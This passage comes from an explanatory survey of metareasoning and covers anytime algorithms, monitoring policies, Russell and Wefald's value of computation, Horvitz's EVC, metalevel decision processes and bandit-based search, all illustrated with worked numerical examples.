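| 3 minutes | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.759 | 0.738 |
| 6 minutes | 2.23 | 3.77 | 0.966 | 0.948 |

A designer can work out such a table in advance, so that the program only has to look up the split when a patient arrives. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, Zilberstein (1994) calls this *compilation*. The compiled program is a contract algorithm, because it must be given the total time before it can divide it. The doubling schedule can then make it interruptible. Zilberstein reports that when A. Pos did this with a system for finding faulty components, the system ran about half as fast, which is much better than the worst-case slowdown of a factor of four.

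Zilberstein's example also has a diagnosis followed by a treatment, but he adds the two qualities instead of multiplying them. With three minutes and the profiles above, his formula gives the diagnosis 1.23 minutes, almost the same as when the qualities are multiplied. With less than about 0.35 minutes, however, it gives all the time to diagnosis and none to treatment, so the result would have zero quality if the qualities multiply. The designer therefore has to know how the second module responds to a poor input, which a conditional performance profile describes.

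With two modules, a computer can try every way of splitting the time between them. The number of possible splits grows very quickly as modules are added, and Zilberstein proved that the general problem is NP-complete in the strong sense. No known method avoids explosive growth in computation in the worst case, even when the time being divided is measured in coarser units.

He found three conditions that make the problem manageable:

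- Each module passes its output to only one other module.
- Better input never makes a module's output worse.
- No module has more than some fixed number of inputs.

Under these conditions, the designer can combine a module with the ones that feed it, work out the best profile for the group, and then treat the group as a single module. The work grows only in proportion to the number of modules, and the result is still optimal. Zilberstein gives the example of a speech recognizer that classifies the speaker's accent, suggests what the speaker may have said, and then checks which suggestion makes linguistic sense.

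The first condition fails most often in real systems. If a robot's vision software feeds both its path planner and its object recognizer, extra time on vision helps both, so the designer can't choose the time for one branch without considering the other. Zilberstein has approximate methods for these cases, but they don't guarantee the best division of time.

He also describes a simulated robot that combined a vision module with a planner, which starts with a rough route and refines it piece by piece. The planner took about 30% as long as a standard search, and its paths were about 10% longer than the shortest.

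### Checking progress during a run

So far, the agent has decided before it starts how long to think. Zilberstein showed that deciding in advance loses nothing if the agent can predict how good its answer will be at each future moment and what an answer of that quality will be worth then. In practice, the same algorithm does better on some problems than on others, and an agent that monitors its progress can adjust its thinking time.

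The easiest time to check the quality of the results so far is between modules. Suppose that the medical program has no fixed deadline, but that each minute of delay lowers the value of its result by 0.1. It expects 1.2 minutes of work to produce a diagnosis of quality 0.91. If so, it should work on the therapy for about 2.2 minutes, until another minute would add less value than the delay takes away. If the diagnosis has a quality of only 0.5, it should spend 1.6 minutes on the therapy instead, because a better therapy plan is worth less when the diagnosis is doubtful.

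An agent can also check an interruptible algorithm while it runs. If returns diminish and delay reduces utility at a constant rate, the agent can stop once another moment of computing would add less utility than the delay would remove. Zilberstein proved that this rule is still optimal when each further moment of delay removes more utility than the last, provided the agent checks continuously. His proof ignores the time and computation that checking takes. For instance, a robot may have to simulate a route to judge it, and the planner may have to wait while it does.

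Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, decide when to check as well as when to stop. Their method uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem that unfolds in stages by starting with the last stage and working backwards. This produces a table that the agent uses at each check to decide, based on the current quality and elapsed time, whether to act now, run longer and then act, or run longer and check again.

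A small invented example shows how to build the table. A planner has to act within four minutes. A poor plan is worth 2, a fair plan 6 and a good plan 10, and the planner starts with a poor one. Each minute, a poor plan has a 50% chance of becoming fair and a fair plan has a 50% chance of becoming good. Each minute subtracts 1 from the plan's value, and each check subtracts 0.2. For simplicity, checks take no time.

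Consider a planner that finds a fair plan after two minutes. If it acts at once, it gets 6. If it runs for one more minute and then acts, it expects a plan worth 8, or 7 after paying for the minute. Two more minutes also give 7. The remaining option is to run for one minute and check again. Half the time, the plan is then good and the planner acts, for 10. Otherwise the plan is still fair with a minute left, and the table already has the value of that situation, which is 7. The average is 8.5, and after paying 1.2 for the minute and the check, the planner keeps 7.3. Checking again is therefore the best choice. The same calculation for every combination gives this table:

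| Current plan | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Run 2 more, then check | Run 2 more, then act | Run 1 more, then act |
| Fair | Run 1 more, then check | Run 1 more, then check | Run 1 more, then act |
| Good | Act | Act | Act |

The best choice at the start is to run for two minutes before the first check. Checking after one minute would waste money, because the plan can't yet be good enough to stop. If the plan is poor after two minutes, the planner uses all the remaining time without checking again, because nothing it could see after three minutes would change its decision.

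With this table, the planner's expected net value is 4.95, compared with 4.5 for the best fixed allocation, which is either three or four minutes. If checks carried no penalty, the planner could check every minute and expect 5.25. Once the penalty for a check exceeds 0.5, the planner does best not to check at all. Checking helps only because runs differ. Some plans become good after two minutes, and others are still poor after four. If every run followed the average profile exactly, the planner would learn nothing new from a check.

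The table depends on knowing how likely the plan is to improve. An earlier paper, *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992), offers an alternative. If the agent has a model of how long a task takes, what resources it uses and what meeting the deadline is worth, it can use dynamic programming to find the best rule for when to continue or give up. Without a model, it can learn the same rule from experience through temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly adjusts the estimated value of a situation towards the estimate for the situation that follows it.

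Later researchers have tried to reduce the preparation further. Some programs fit a curve to the quality readings from the current run and use it to predict when further work will stop being worthwhile. This avoids measuring a profile beforehand, but the prediction can be wrong if the run stalls early and recovers later. Other programs learn when to stop by trial and error, which requires many similar problems. In route planning and other searches, a program can estimate how much work remains by dividing its estimated distance from the goal by how fast that distance has been shrinking.

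*Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) extends the problem to several agents working at once, again with a penalty for each check. An agent's decision to stop may then depend on the others' progress, and checking that progress also carries a penalty.

### When the options themselves expire

In the problems above, the agent can use its algorithms' answers up to a deadline. When an agent plans a journey, however, each possible plan may have its own deadline, which the agent may not know until it has worked out the details. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues studied this problem in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (2019). Their example is a traveller who can get to the airport by taxi or by bus. Working out the details of the bus journey is useful only if the traveller can finish planning it before the bus leaves.

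An earlier planner dealt with this by dropping plans once it was too late to start them. Shperberg and colleagues point out that this isn't enough. If two unfinished plans each need five more minutes of work and both expire in six minutes, a planner that divides its time equally will finish neither, so it should work on only one.

In their model, one processor works on several unfinished plans. For each plan, the agent has a probability distribution for how much work it still needs and another for when it expires. The agent tries to maximize the chance that at least one plan is finished before it expires. A second finished plan adds nothing, whereas the robot at the conveyor belt collects value from every object.

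When the agent knows the deadlines, a logarithm connects the two problems. The chance that every plan fails is the product of the plans' individual chances of failure. If one plan has a 50% chance of failing and another 20%, the chance that both fail is 10%. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the agent can treat the reduction in the logarithm of each plan's failure probability as a gain and add up the gains, as the robot did for its objects. If these gains diminish with time, the backward procedure gives the best schedule. Shperberg and colleagues call their version ScheduleDR.

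They also found a connection to a problem in factory scheduling. A manager has several jobs with deadlines, can pay to make any job run faster, and wants to meet every deadline at the lowest total cost. Cutting the planning time for a journey raises its chance of failure, much as cutting the time for a job raises its cost. The agent can therefore also use methods developed for factories, provided that extra planning time brings diminishing gains.

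Without that condition, finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the agent knows every deadline. Uncertain deadlines add another difficulty, because the best next step may depend on what happens along the way. In a three-plan example from the paper, the best fixed order succeeds 75% of the time, while an agent that switches to a different second plan if the first one fails early succeeds 75.5%. Shperberg and colleagues leave open whether a fixed order can always do nearly as well as an agent that adapts.

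Real planning problems rarely have diminishing returns from the start. A plan usually needs some work before the agent has any real chance of finishing it, and the backward procedure tends to overlook such plans. Shperberg and colleagues therefore propose a greedy method that chooses only what to work on next. For each plan, it finds the running time *e* that maximizes −ln(1 − *f*)/*e*, where *f* is the chance that the plan will be ready in time if the agent works on it for *e* minutes. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success after two minutes and another has an 80% chance after six. Their scores are 0.35 and 0.27 per minute, so the agent starts with the first. The method can also add a bonus for plans that will expire soon.

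They tested the methods on artificial distributions and on data from a planner for a robot logistics competition, with between 2 and 100 unfinished plans and 500 attempts in each setting. The table gives the average share of attempts in which at least one plan was ready in time:

| Method | Known deadlines | Uncertain deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82% | 73% |
| ScheduleDR | 78% | 41% |
| Most promising plan first | 58% | 45% |
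| Equal turns | 33% | 39% |
| Random choice | 35% | 41% |

ScheduleDR did nearly as well as the greedy method when the agent knew the deadlines, but its advantage disappeared when it had to replace each uncertain deadline with a single estimate. On the logistics data with uncertain deadlines and 100 plans, the greedy method succeeded in 85% of attempts, ScheduleDR in 77% and the best of the simple methods in 38%.

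Shperberg and colleagues could compute the optimal policy only for some of the smallest problems, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of plans. On the artificial problems with two plans, the greedy method scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower than the optimal policy. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because in one setting choosing the most promising plan scored 70%, while the optimal policy scored 67%.

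The greedy results may also be slightly too favorable, since the table uses the best settings the researchers found for each method. The best setting for the greedy method gave no bonus to plans that would expire soon, but urgency may still matter, because each plan's score already includes the chance of finishing in time. The tests also used a fixed set of unfinished plans. A working planner constantly adds and discards plans, so it would have to update its estimates and choose again after almost every step.

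## The value of a computation

Most of the schedulers described so far decide how long to run a whole algorithm, using statistics about how well it usually does. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald designed an agent that instead chooses one small computation at a time, such as examining a single position in a game, and judges it by its effect on the current decision. Like Matheson, they held that a computation is valuable only if it may lead the agent to a better action than it would otherwise have taken.

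Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 10. Action B is worth either 4 or 12, with equal chance, and the agent could work out which. B's expected value is 8, so without further thought the agent chooses A and gets 10. If it works out B's value first, half the time it finds 12 and switches to B, and half the time it finds 4 and keeps A. The agent's expected value is then ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11. The computation has an expected gain of 1, so it is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.

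All of the gain comes from cases in which the agent switches. The computation would gain nothing if B were worth either 1 or 9, because the agent would choose A whatever it found, or if B were worth either 11 or 19, because the agent would then always choose B. The agent is as uncertain about B in these versions as in the original, since the two possible values are still 8 apart.

A computation may also be too unreliable to improve a decision. Suppose it gives the right answer about B only 75% of the time. If it returns 12, B's expected value rises from 8 to 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, which only equals the value of A. The agent has learned something about B, but the computation has no value for this decision. With 90% accuracy, B's expected value after a result of 12 is 11.2, and the expected gain from the computation is 0.6.

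### The net value of thinking

Russell and Wefald gave a general formula for the value of a computation in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes how they derived it. The agent has a current best action, α. After a computation *S*, it may prefer a different action, α′. The value of *S* is the utility of acting after the computation minus the utility of acting now.

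To account for delay, Russell and Wefald separate an action's *intrinsic utility*, which is what it would be worth if taken at once, from the cost of time. They assume that this cost is the same whichever action the agent finally takes, and that it depends only on how long the computation lasts. The earlier example of the waiting taxi satisfies both conditions, as long as the charge for waiting is the same wherever the passenger decides to go. The net value is then

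V(*S*) = U(α′) − U(α) − TC(|*S*|),

where U is intrinsic utility, |*S*| is the duration of the computation and TC is the cost of that much time.

The agent doesn't know what α′ will be until it has run the computation, so it has to work with an expected benefit. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a conference paper from 1990 that appeared online much later, gives the expression for a computation about an action that isn't currently the best:

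expected benefit = ∫ₐ^∞ *p*(*x*)(*x* − *a*) d*x*.

Here *a* is the value of the current best action, and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other action's estimated value after the computation. Results below *a* add nothing to the computation's value, because the agent would keep its current choice. For a computation about the current best action, only results that lower its value below that of the second-best action count.

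The next table applies the expression to an action whose new estimate follows a bell curve around the current one. The columns show how far the computation typically moves the estimate, measured by the standard deviation.

| Current gap between the actions | Typical change of 1 | Typical change of 2 | Typical change of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 4 | under 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

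A computation that typically changes an action's estimated value by 1 is worth 0.40 when the actions' estimates are equal, but almost nothing when one is higher by 2. The agent should therefore focus its computation on close choices and on estimates that could still change a lot.

Russell and Wefald's ideal agent keeps running the computation with the highest net value until every remaining computation has a negative one, and then acts. A computation has a negative net value either because it takes too much time for what it might gain or because no result could change the agent's choice. Before the agent subtracts the loss from delay, the expected benefit can't be negative, because the agent can keep its original choice. This assumes that the agent interprets the results correctly, since an agent that misjudges them can switch from a good choice to a bad one.

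### When one step isn't enough

Looking only one step ahead can make useful thinking appear worthless. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 14 if it passes two independent tests and 2 otherwise. B has an even chance of passing each test, so its expected value is ¼ × 14 + ¾ × 2 = 5, below A's. If the agent runs one test and B passes, B's expected value rises to 8. If B fails, its value falls to 2. The agent chooses A either way, so the one-step value of the test is zero. The same is true of the other test, so an agent that looks only one step ahead runs neither.

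A better plan is to run the second test only if the first passes. Both pass a quarter of the time, and the agent then takes B for 14. Otherwise it takes A for 10. The expected value is 11, a gain of 1. The agent runs 1.5 tests on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each test lowers the agent's utility by less than ⅔. Once the first test has passed, B is worth 14 or 2 with equal chance, and running the second test has an expected gain of 2. The first test is valuable because it can lead to this situation.

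Russell and Wefald's theory also covers computations that aren't the last one before the agent acts. The value of such a computation is an average over everything the agent might compute afterwards, weighted by probability. But to calculate this average, an agent has to predict its own future thinking, which may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Wefald's *meta-greedy* agent therefore compares individual steps instead of whole sequences. Under the *single-step assumption*, it values each step as if the agent were going to act immediately afterwards. They used this assumption to build a successful game program, but *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) shows that it is untenable in general.

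An agent that relies on the assumption tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues proved that it never keeps thinking when it should stop, and they measured the effect of stopping too early in a simulated choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. The agent could simulate any option before choosing one, but each simulation carried a penalty. Suppose the leading option has succeeded in 8 of 10 simulations and another in 5 of 10. Their method estimates the success rates at 75% and 50%. One more success would raise the weaker option only to 54%, and one more failure would lower the leader only to 69%, so no single simulation can change the choice. In the experiment, the single-step rule soon reached this point, and its results stopped improving even as the penalty shrank.

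Hay and colleagues got the best results from what they call a *blinkered* policy, under which the agent considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern one action. This solves the two-test problem, because both tests concern B. The agent can still miss a change of choice that depends on computations about two actions. Suppose A is worth 9 or 11 and B is worth 6.5 or 9.5, with equal chances. Learning only one of these values can't change the choice of A, but the agent should switch to B if it finds that A is worth 9 and B is worth 9.5.

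The blinkered policy relies on a condition close to Russell and Wefald's other main simplification, *subtree independence*. A game program can treat each available move as the start of a separate tree of later positions. Under subtree independence, examining a position in one tree affects only that move's estimate. The program can then hold the other moves' values fixed, which makes the calculation much easier.

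Assuming that the values of other moves stay fixed causes errors when two moves depend on the same facts. Suppose move A is worth 10 and move B is worth 8, but both rely on the same pawn. Examining the pawn's position is equally likely to raise both values by 4 or lower both by 4. A program that treats A as fixed calculates an expected gain of 1, because B might rise to 12. The true gain is zero, because A stays 2 ahead of B either way. If the pawn instead helps one move and hurts the other, the better move will be worth either 12 or 14, so the true expected gain is 3, but the program still calculates 1.

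### Experiments with games and routes

Russell and Wefald tested their approach on the two-player board game Othello. Programs for such games normally use *alpha-beta search*, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that can't affect the result. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, varies the depth. It expands a position by generating and evaluating the positions that can follow it. It always chooses the expansion with the highest expected net value, and it makes its move when no expansion is worth the time. They report that MGSS* clearly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while expanding far fewer positions.

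MGSS* can often rule out a position without calculating the expected benefit of examining it. Suppose the program's best move is worth 10. After another move, the opponent has two replies, leading to positions worth 6 and 7 to the program. The opponent would choose the first, so the move is worth 6. Examining either position alone is pointless. If the value of the second position rises, the opponent still chooses the first, and if it falls below 6, the move only gets worse. However high the value of the first position rises, the opponent can switch replies and hold the program to 7. Russell and Wefald call such positions *irrelevant*. A program that judges the benefit of examining each position separately will therefore ignore this move, even though examining both might show that it is worth more than 10.

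MGSS* always evaluated every position that could follow the one it was expanding. In the 1990 paper, Russell let the program evaluate them one at a time, so that it could stop as soon as the rest no longer mattered. He played the new version, MGSS2, against alpha-beta search from random starting positions, again with the same evaluation function on both sides:

| Opponent | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
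|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves deep | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves deep | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 needed about a fifth as many nodes (positions in the search tree) as the shallow search and a sixtieth as many as the deep one. Russell called these results preliminary, and eight games are too few to show that MGSS2 played better than the deep search. If the two were equally good, MGSS2 would still win at least six of eight games about one time in seven. Russell had also adjusted the penalty for time in each match so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent. The evidence that MGSS2 saved computation is stronger because the difference in nodes is so large, but node counts leave out the time it spent deciding which nodes to examine.

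Russell and Wefald also applied their theory to finding routes. *Application to Problem-Solving Search* (Prasangsit, 1999) describes their program DTA*, which chooses one move at a time by estimating the cost of the best route that begins with each move. With a suitable heuristic, looking further along a route can raise its estimated cost but never lower it, so examining the second-best move is useless. The program can change its choice only by finding that the move it currently ranks best has a higher cost than estimated.

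Suppose the second-best move has an estimated cost of 24, and the favourite has three continuations with estimates of 20, 22 and 23. The favourite is as good as its best continuation, so all three estimates have to rise above 24 before the program switches. DTA* examines the continuation estimated at 20 first because it is the least likely to rise that far. If its estimate stays below 24, the program does not need to examine the other two.

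Parsons, in *Book reviews*, reports that the approach outperformed existing search methods at Othello and that results on sliding-tile puzzles and a computer vision problem were similarly encouraging. He cautions that the agent needs numerical probabilities and utilities, which are very hard to establish when time is short. MGSS* took its probabilities from statistics that Russell and Wefald had gathered on Othello positions, so a new game would need new statistics. Parsons notes that they also considered letting a program learn better numbers from experience. The method didn't replace alpha-beta search, which, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, still dominates in Othello along with its variants.

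More than twenty years later, Hay and colleagues applied the same principle to the board game Go without needing such statistics. Their program, a modified version of Pachi, evaluates moves by simulating many games. Pachi normally chooses what to simulate using a rule called UCT, which comes from the mathematics of slot machines. Each trial of a bad machine loses real money, so UCT avoids moves that look weak. But losing a simulated game is no worse than winning one, so the program can check a weak-looking move if the result might change its choice.

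Hay and colleagues replaced UCT only for the first move of each simulated game. They calculated an upper limit on the value of further simulations, which holds for any distribution of results within a fixed range. When this limit fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. They chose the threshold by experiment and ran each test 1,000 times on a 9 × 9 board. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version. Stopping early helped less with fewer simulations, because it led to poor moves. It also helped less with many more, because the saved simulations had little value later.

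### Horvitz's expected value of computation

While Russell and Wefald were working on games, Horvitz and colleagues applied the same idea to medical decisions. They defined the *expected value of computation*, or EVC, as

EVC = Σ *u*(*v*′, *r*′) *p*(*v*′ | *r*′) − *u*(*v*, *r*).

Here *v* describes the current result and *r* the resources used so far, such as time and memory. The symbols *v*′ and *r*′ describe them after more computation, and the sum is over every result the computation might produce. The utility *u* depends on both the result and the resources. If *u* is the sum of a term for the result and a term for the resources, the EVC is the expected improvement in the result minus the utility lost by using the extra resources, which has the same form as Russell and Wefald's formula.

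Their example is again an intensive-care patient with difficulty breathing, this time a 75-year-old woman. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is ventilated unnecessarily, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. If she is in failure and goes untreated, her heart may stop. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of failure, *p*, is above a threshold that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose ventilation has a value of 60 for a patient in failure and −40 for one who isn't. It is then worthwhile when 60*p* > 40(1 − *p*), so the threshold is 0.4.

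The program calculates this probability from a network of connected medical facts. Before it finishes, it has only a lower and an upper bound. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, it should recommend the ventilator at once, because the final figure must be above 0.4 and further computation can't change the advice. If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.8, the final figure might fall on either side of 0.4. Horvitz and colleagues treat every value between the bounds as equally likely, so the program would act on the midpoint, 0.5, and recommend the ventilator. This has an expected value of 10 compared with no treatment. If the program could finish instantly, it would avoid unnecessary treatment whenever the final figure was below 0.4, and the expected value would be 13.3. The difference, 3.3, is the *expected value of perfect computation*, the most that any real computation could be worth here.

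To estimate what a real computation would add, Horvitz and colleagues measured how quickly the bounds narrowed on ALARM, a network of 37 connected facts about patients in intensive care. Their method split the calculation into 144 simpler problems and solved the ones with the highest prior probability first. Each took about 12 seconds on their computer, so solving all of them would have taken nearly half an hour. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

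The program can use this rate to compare different amounts of further computation for the invented patient above. For the next table, we assume that the narrower bounds are equally likely to fall anywhere within the present ones, and that each 36 seconds of delay reduces utility by 0.5.

| Further computing | Distance between bounds | Expected gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.30 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
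| 72 seconds | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 108 seconds | 0.075 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 144 seconds | 0.0375 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Of these options, 108 seconds is the best. A program that considered only the next 36 seconds would stop immediately, for the same reason that the agent with two tests ran neither. Horvitz and colleagues' rule is to stop when no length of further computing has a positive net value.

In their trials with ALARM, the estimate could cross the treatment threshold long before the program finished its calculation, and a partial calculation could provide much of the value of a perfect one. They called this work preliminary. The trials used estimated utilities and one piece of evidence at a time, and involved no patients.

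Russell and Wefald's formula gives the value of a single step within a search, so a program can use it to choose which position to examine next. The medical version gives the value of running a procedure for longer. A program can use it to decide when to stop or which procedure to use, but the procedure itself determines the order of its steps. MGSS* needs an estimate of how expanding a position is likely to change the value of a move, while the medical program needs an estimate of how quickly its bounds narrow.

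The two also treat delay differently. Russell and Wefald subtract the same time cost from every action, so delay never changes which action is better. In the general EVC formula it can, because utility depends on the result and the time together. In the medical example, delay harms only a patient who needs the ventilator. If waiting reduces the gain from treating such a patient from 60 to 40, the threshold for recommending a ventilator rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The program should then stop recommending one for a patient with a 45% probability of failure, although recommending one earlier would have been right.

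## Deliberation as a sequence of decisions

An agent that judges each computation separately can overlook one whose only use is to make another worthwhile. To avoid this, it has to plan its whole deliberation, including what it will compute after each possible result. Hay and colleagues wrote this planning problem as a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Each action brings a reward, and the chance of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

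In their *metalevel decision process*, a state is the list of results that the agent has obtained so far. In every state, the agent can either run another computation or stop. A computation adds one result to the list and has a reward of −*c*, where *c* is the cost of computing. When the agent stops, it takes the option with the highest expected utility given its results, and that expected utility is its final reward. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state. If it runs *N* computations and stops in state *S*, its value is

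E[maxᵢ μᵢ(*S*) − *cN*],

where μᵢ(*S*) is the expected utility of option *i* in that state.

The earlier problem with two tests shows how to solve such a process. Option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 14 if it passes both tests and 2 otherwise, with an even chance of passing each. Suppose each test lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. The agent works backwards from the state in which B has passed one test. Running the other test then gives an expected utility of ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 0.5 = 11.5, which is better than stopping with 10. At the start, running a test therefore gives ½ × 11.5 + ½ × 10 − 0.5 = 10.25, which is also better than 10, so the agent should run it.

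### How much thinking can be worthwhile

The first general result limits how much an optimal agent computes on average. If the agent could learn the exact utility of every option without computing, the improvement in its decision would be the value of perfect information, which Howard had calculated for the bidding company. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations under an optimal policy is at most this value divided by *c*.

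The proof compares an optimal policy with stopping immediately. The optimal policy does at least as well, so its computations must improve the decision on average by at least *c* × E[*N*], the utility it expects to lose by computing. They can't improve the decision by more than perfect information would. If perfect information is worth 1 and each computation reduces utility by 0.05, an optimal agent therefore runs at most 20 computations on average.

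Two further results concern the *myopic policy*, which relies on Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption. The first is that whenever the myopic policy continues, the optimal policy does too. The myopic policy continues only when running one computation and then stopping is better than stopping now. An optimal agent could follow the same plan, so stopping now can't be optimal.

The myopic policy can stop too early, as it does in the problem with two tests. But if it would stop in the current state and in every state that the agent could reach by computing further, the optimal policy stops too. In any plan with a limited number of steps, the agent loses nothing by dropping the last computation, because the myopic policy would have stopped before it. The previous computation is now the last one, so the agent can drop that as well, and so on until none are left. The result also holds for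 plans without a step limit, because the chance that a plan worth following is still running falls towards zero as the number of steps grows.

Hay and colleagues used this to find a firm limit for one common problem. The agent chooses between an option with a known success rate λ and an option that has an unknown rate but can be simulated. It initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* simulations, its estimate of the unknown rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

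One more simulation is most useful when this estimate is exactly λ. A success, which has probability λ, would then raise the estimate by (1 − λ)/(*n* + 3), so the expected gain is λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). This shrinks as *n* grows. Once *n* reaches λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3, a further simulation isn't worth its cost whatever the results so far, and the same is true in every later state. The optimal policy must therefore stop. Since λ(1 − λ) is never more than ¼, it runs at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, rounded up to a whole number. (The published proof cites the result about when the optimal policy continues, but it needs the one about when it stops.)

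The table shows the limits when the known success rate is ½. Learning the unknown rate exactly would then be worth ⅛.

| Cost per simulation | Most simulations in any run | Upper limit on the average | States to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 12.5 | 276 |
| 0.001 | 247 | 125 | 30,876 |
| 0.0001 | 2,497 | 1,250 | about 3.1 million |

Because the number of simulations has a limit, a computer can find the optimal policy by working backwards from the longest possible run. The number of states grows with the square of 1/*c*, so dividing *c* by ten makes the calculation take about a hundred times as long. Hay and colleagues suggest doing this calculation when *c* is large or the decision is critical.

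### An optimal agent with no upper limit

In that problem, each simulation can move the estimate less than the one before. Without this property, an optimal agent may have no upper limit on how long it deliberates. In Hay and colleagues' example, one option again has a known success rate of ½, but the other has a rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between successes and failures, however many simulations the agent has run.

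Suppose each simulation lowers the agent's net value by 0.005. The optimal policy is then to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. If successes lead, the higher rate is 80% likely, so the agent takes the uncertain option, which has an expected success rate of 0.6. If failures lead, it takes the known option. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected success rate of the chosen option averages 0.55. The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, which leaves a net value of 0.532, compared with 0.5 for choosing at once. The myopic policy stops after one simulation, because no single further result could change its choice, and its net value is 0.523.

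If the first two simulations give one success and one failure, the agent is back where it started. Whichever rate is the true one, the chance of this is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. (The paper prints 1/3.) The agent then faces exactly the same decision as before, so it should start again:

| Simulations so far | Chance of still being tied |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 18 | 0.07% |

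As this example shows, an optimal agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Perfect information here is worth 1/12, or about 0.083, and after 18 simulations the agent has spent 0.09. About one run in 1,500 is still tied at that point, and the agent should continue, because it can't get back what it has spent and the next simulation is as useful as the first one was. The average number of simulations, 3.6, is still well below the limit of 0.083/0.005, or about 17.

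### Why options can't be ranked separately

A simple way for an agent to choose its next computation is to give each option a score, called an *index*, based only on what it knows about that option, and then run computations on the option with the highest score. In 1979 John Gittins proved that indices give the optimal policy for a large class of gambling problems. Hay and colleagues showed by example that they don't always do so for choosing computations.

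Their example has three options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, in each case with equal chance. The third option has a known value. The agent can inspect option 1 or option 2 to learn its exact value, and each inspection costs 0.2. The table gives the expected net value of each way to begin, if the agent chooses well afterwards:

| Known alternative | Inspect option 1 first | Inspect option 2 first | Stop at once |
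|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.0125 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1375 | 1.20 | 1 |

Suppose the known alternative is worth 0. If the agent inspects option 1 first, it finds 1.5 half the time and takes it. Otherwise it takes option 2, which is worth 1 on average, so the net value is 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05. If the agent inspects option 2 first, it finds 1.75 half the time and takes it. Otherwise it finds 0.25 and does best to inspect option 1 as well, which yields 0.675 on average after subtracting another 0.2. The net value is ½ × 1.75 + ½ × 0.675 − 0.2 = 1.0125.

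When the alternative is worth 1, inspecting option 2 first is better because the agent has something good to fall back on if option 2 turns out badly. The better order reverses when the alternative is worth 0.4, although options 1 and 2 are unchanged. An index for option 1 or option 2 can't depend on the alternative, so it would give the same order in both rows of the table, and that order would be wrong in one of them.

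The alternative also affects whether the agent should compute at all. In this example, the agent should inspect something if the alternative is worth less than 1.35, and otherwise stop. Hay and colleagues proved that the values of a known alternative at which computing is worthwhile always form a single interval, so if raising the alternative's value makes computing no longer worthwhile, raising it further can't make computing worthwhile again.

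Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy takes the alternatives into account without solving the whole problem. To value computations about one option, the agent assumes that the other options are worth their current estimates and considers only the best of them. This leaves one uncertain option and one known alternative, which the agent can compare by working backwards. It does this for every option, runs the computation with the highest value, and repeats the process after each result.

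In the example, when the alternative is worth 0, the blinkered policy values starting with option 1 at 1.05 and starting with option 2 at 0.80. When the alternative is worth 1, the values are 1.05 and 1.175. The policy therefore chooses correctly both times, although it undervalues both inspections in the second case because it ignores the chance to inspect the other option later. In the problem with rates of 1/3 and 2/3, only one option is uncertain, so the blinkered policy is optimal.

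### Slot machines and simulations

UCT, the rule that Pachi normally uses to choose its simulations, comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to lose as little as possible compared with always playing the best one. The total loss over all plays is the *cumulative regret*. The rule UCB1 keeps it low by playing the machine with the highest value of

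*x̄ᵢ* + √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*),

where *x̄ᵢ* is the machine's average payout so far, *nᵢ* is how often the gambler has played it, and *n* is the total number of plays. The second term favours machines that the gambler has rarely tried. UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, applies this rule at each position along a simulated game.

Since simulated losses do no harm, a game program should instead minimize the *simple regret*, the difference in value between the best move and the one it finally makes. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, point out that no rule can minimize both kinds of regret, and that lower cumulative regret often means higher simple regret. Bandit rules also assume that play goes on forever, so they don't specify when the program should stop simulating and move.

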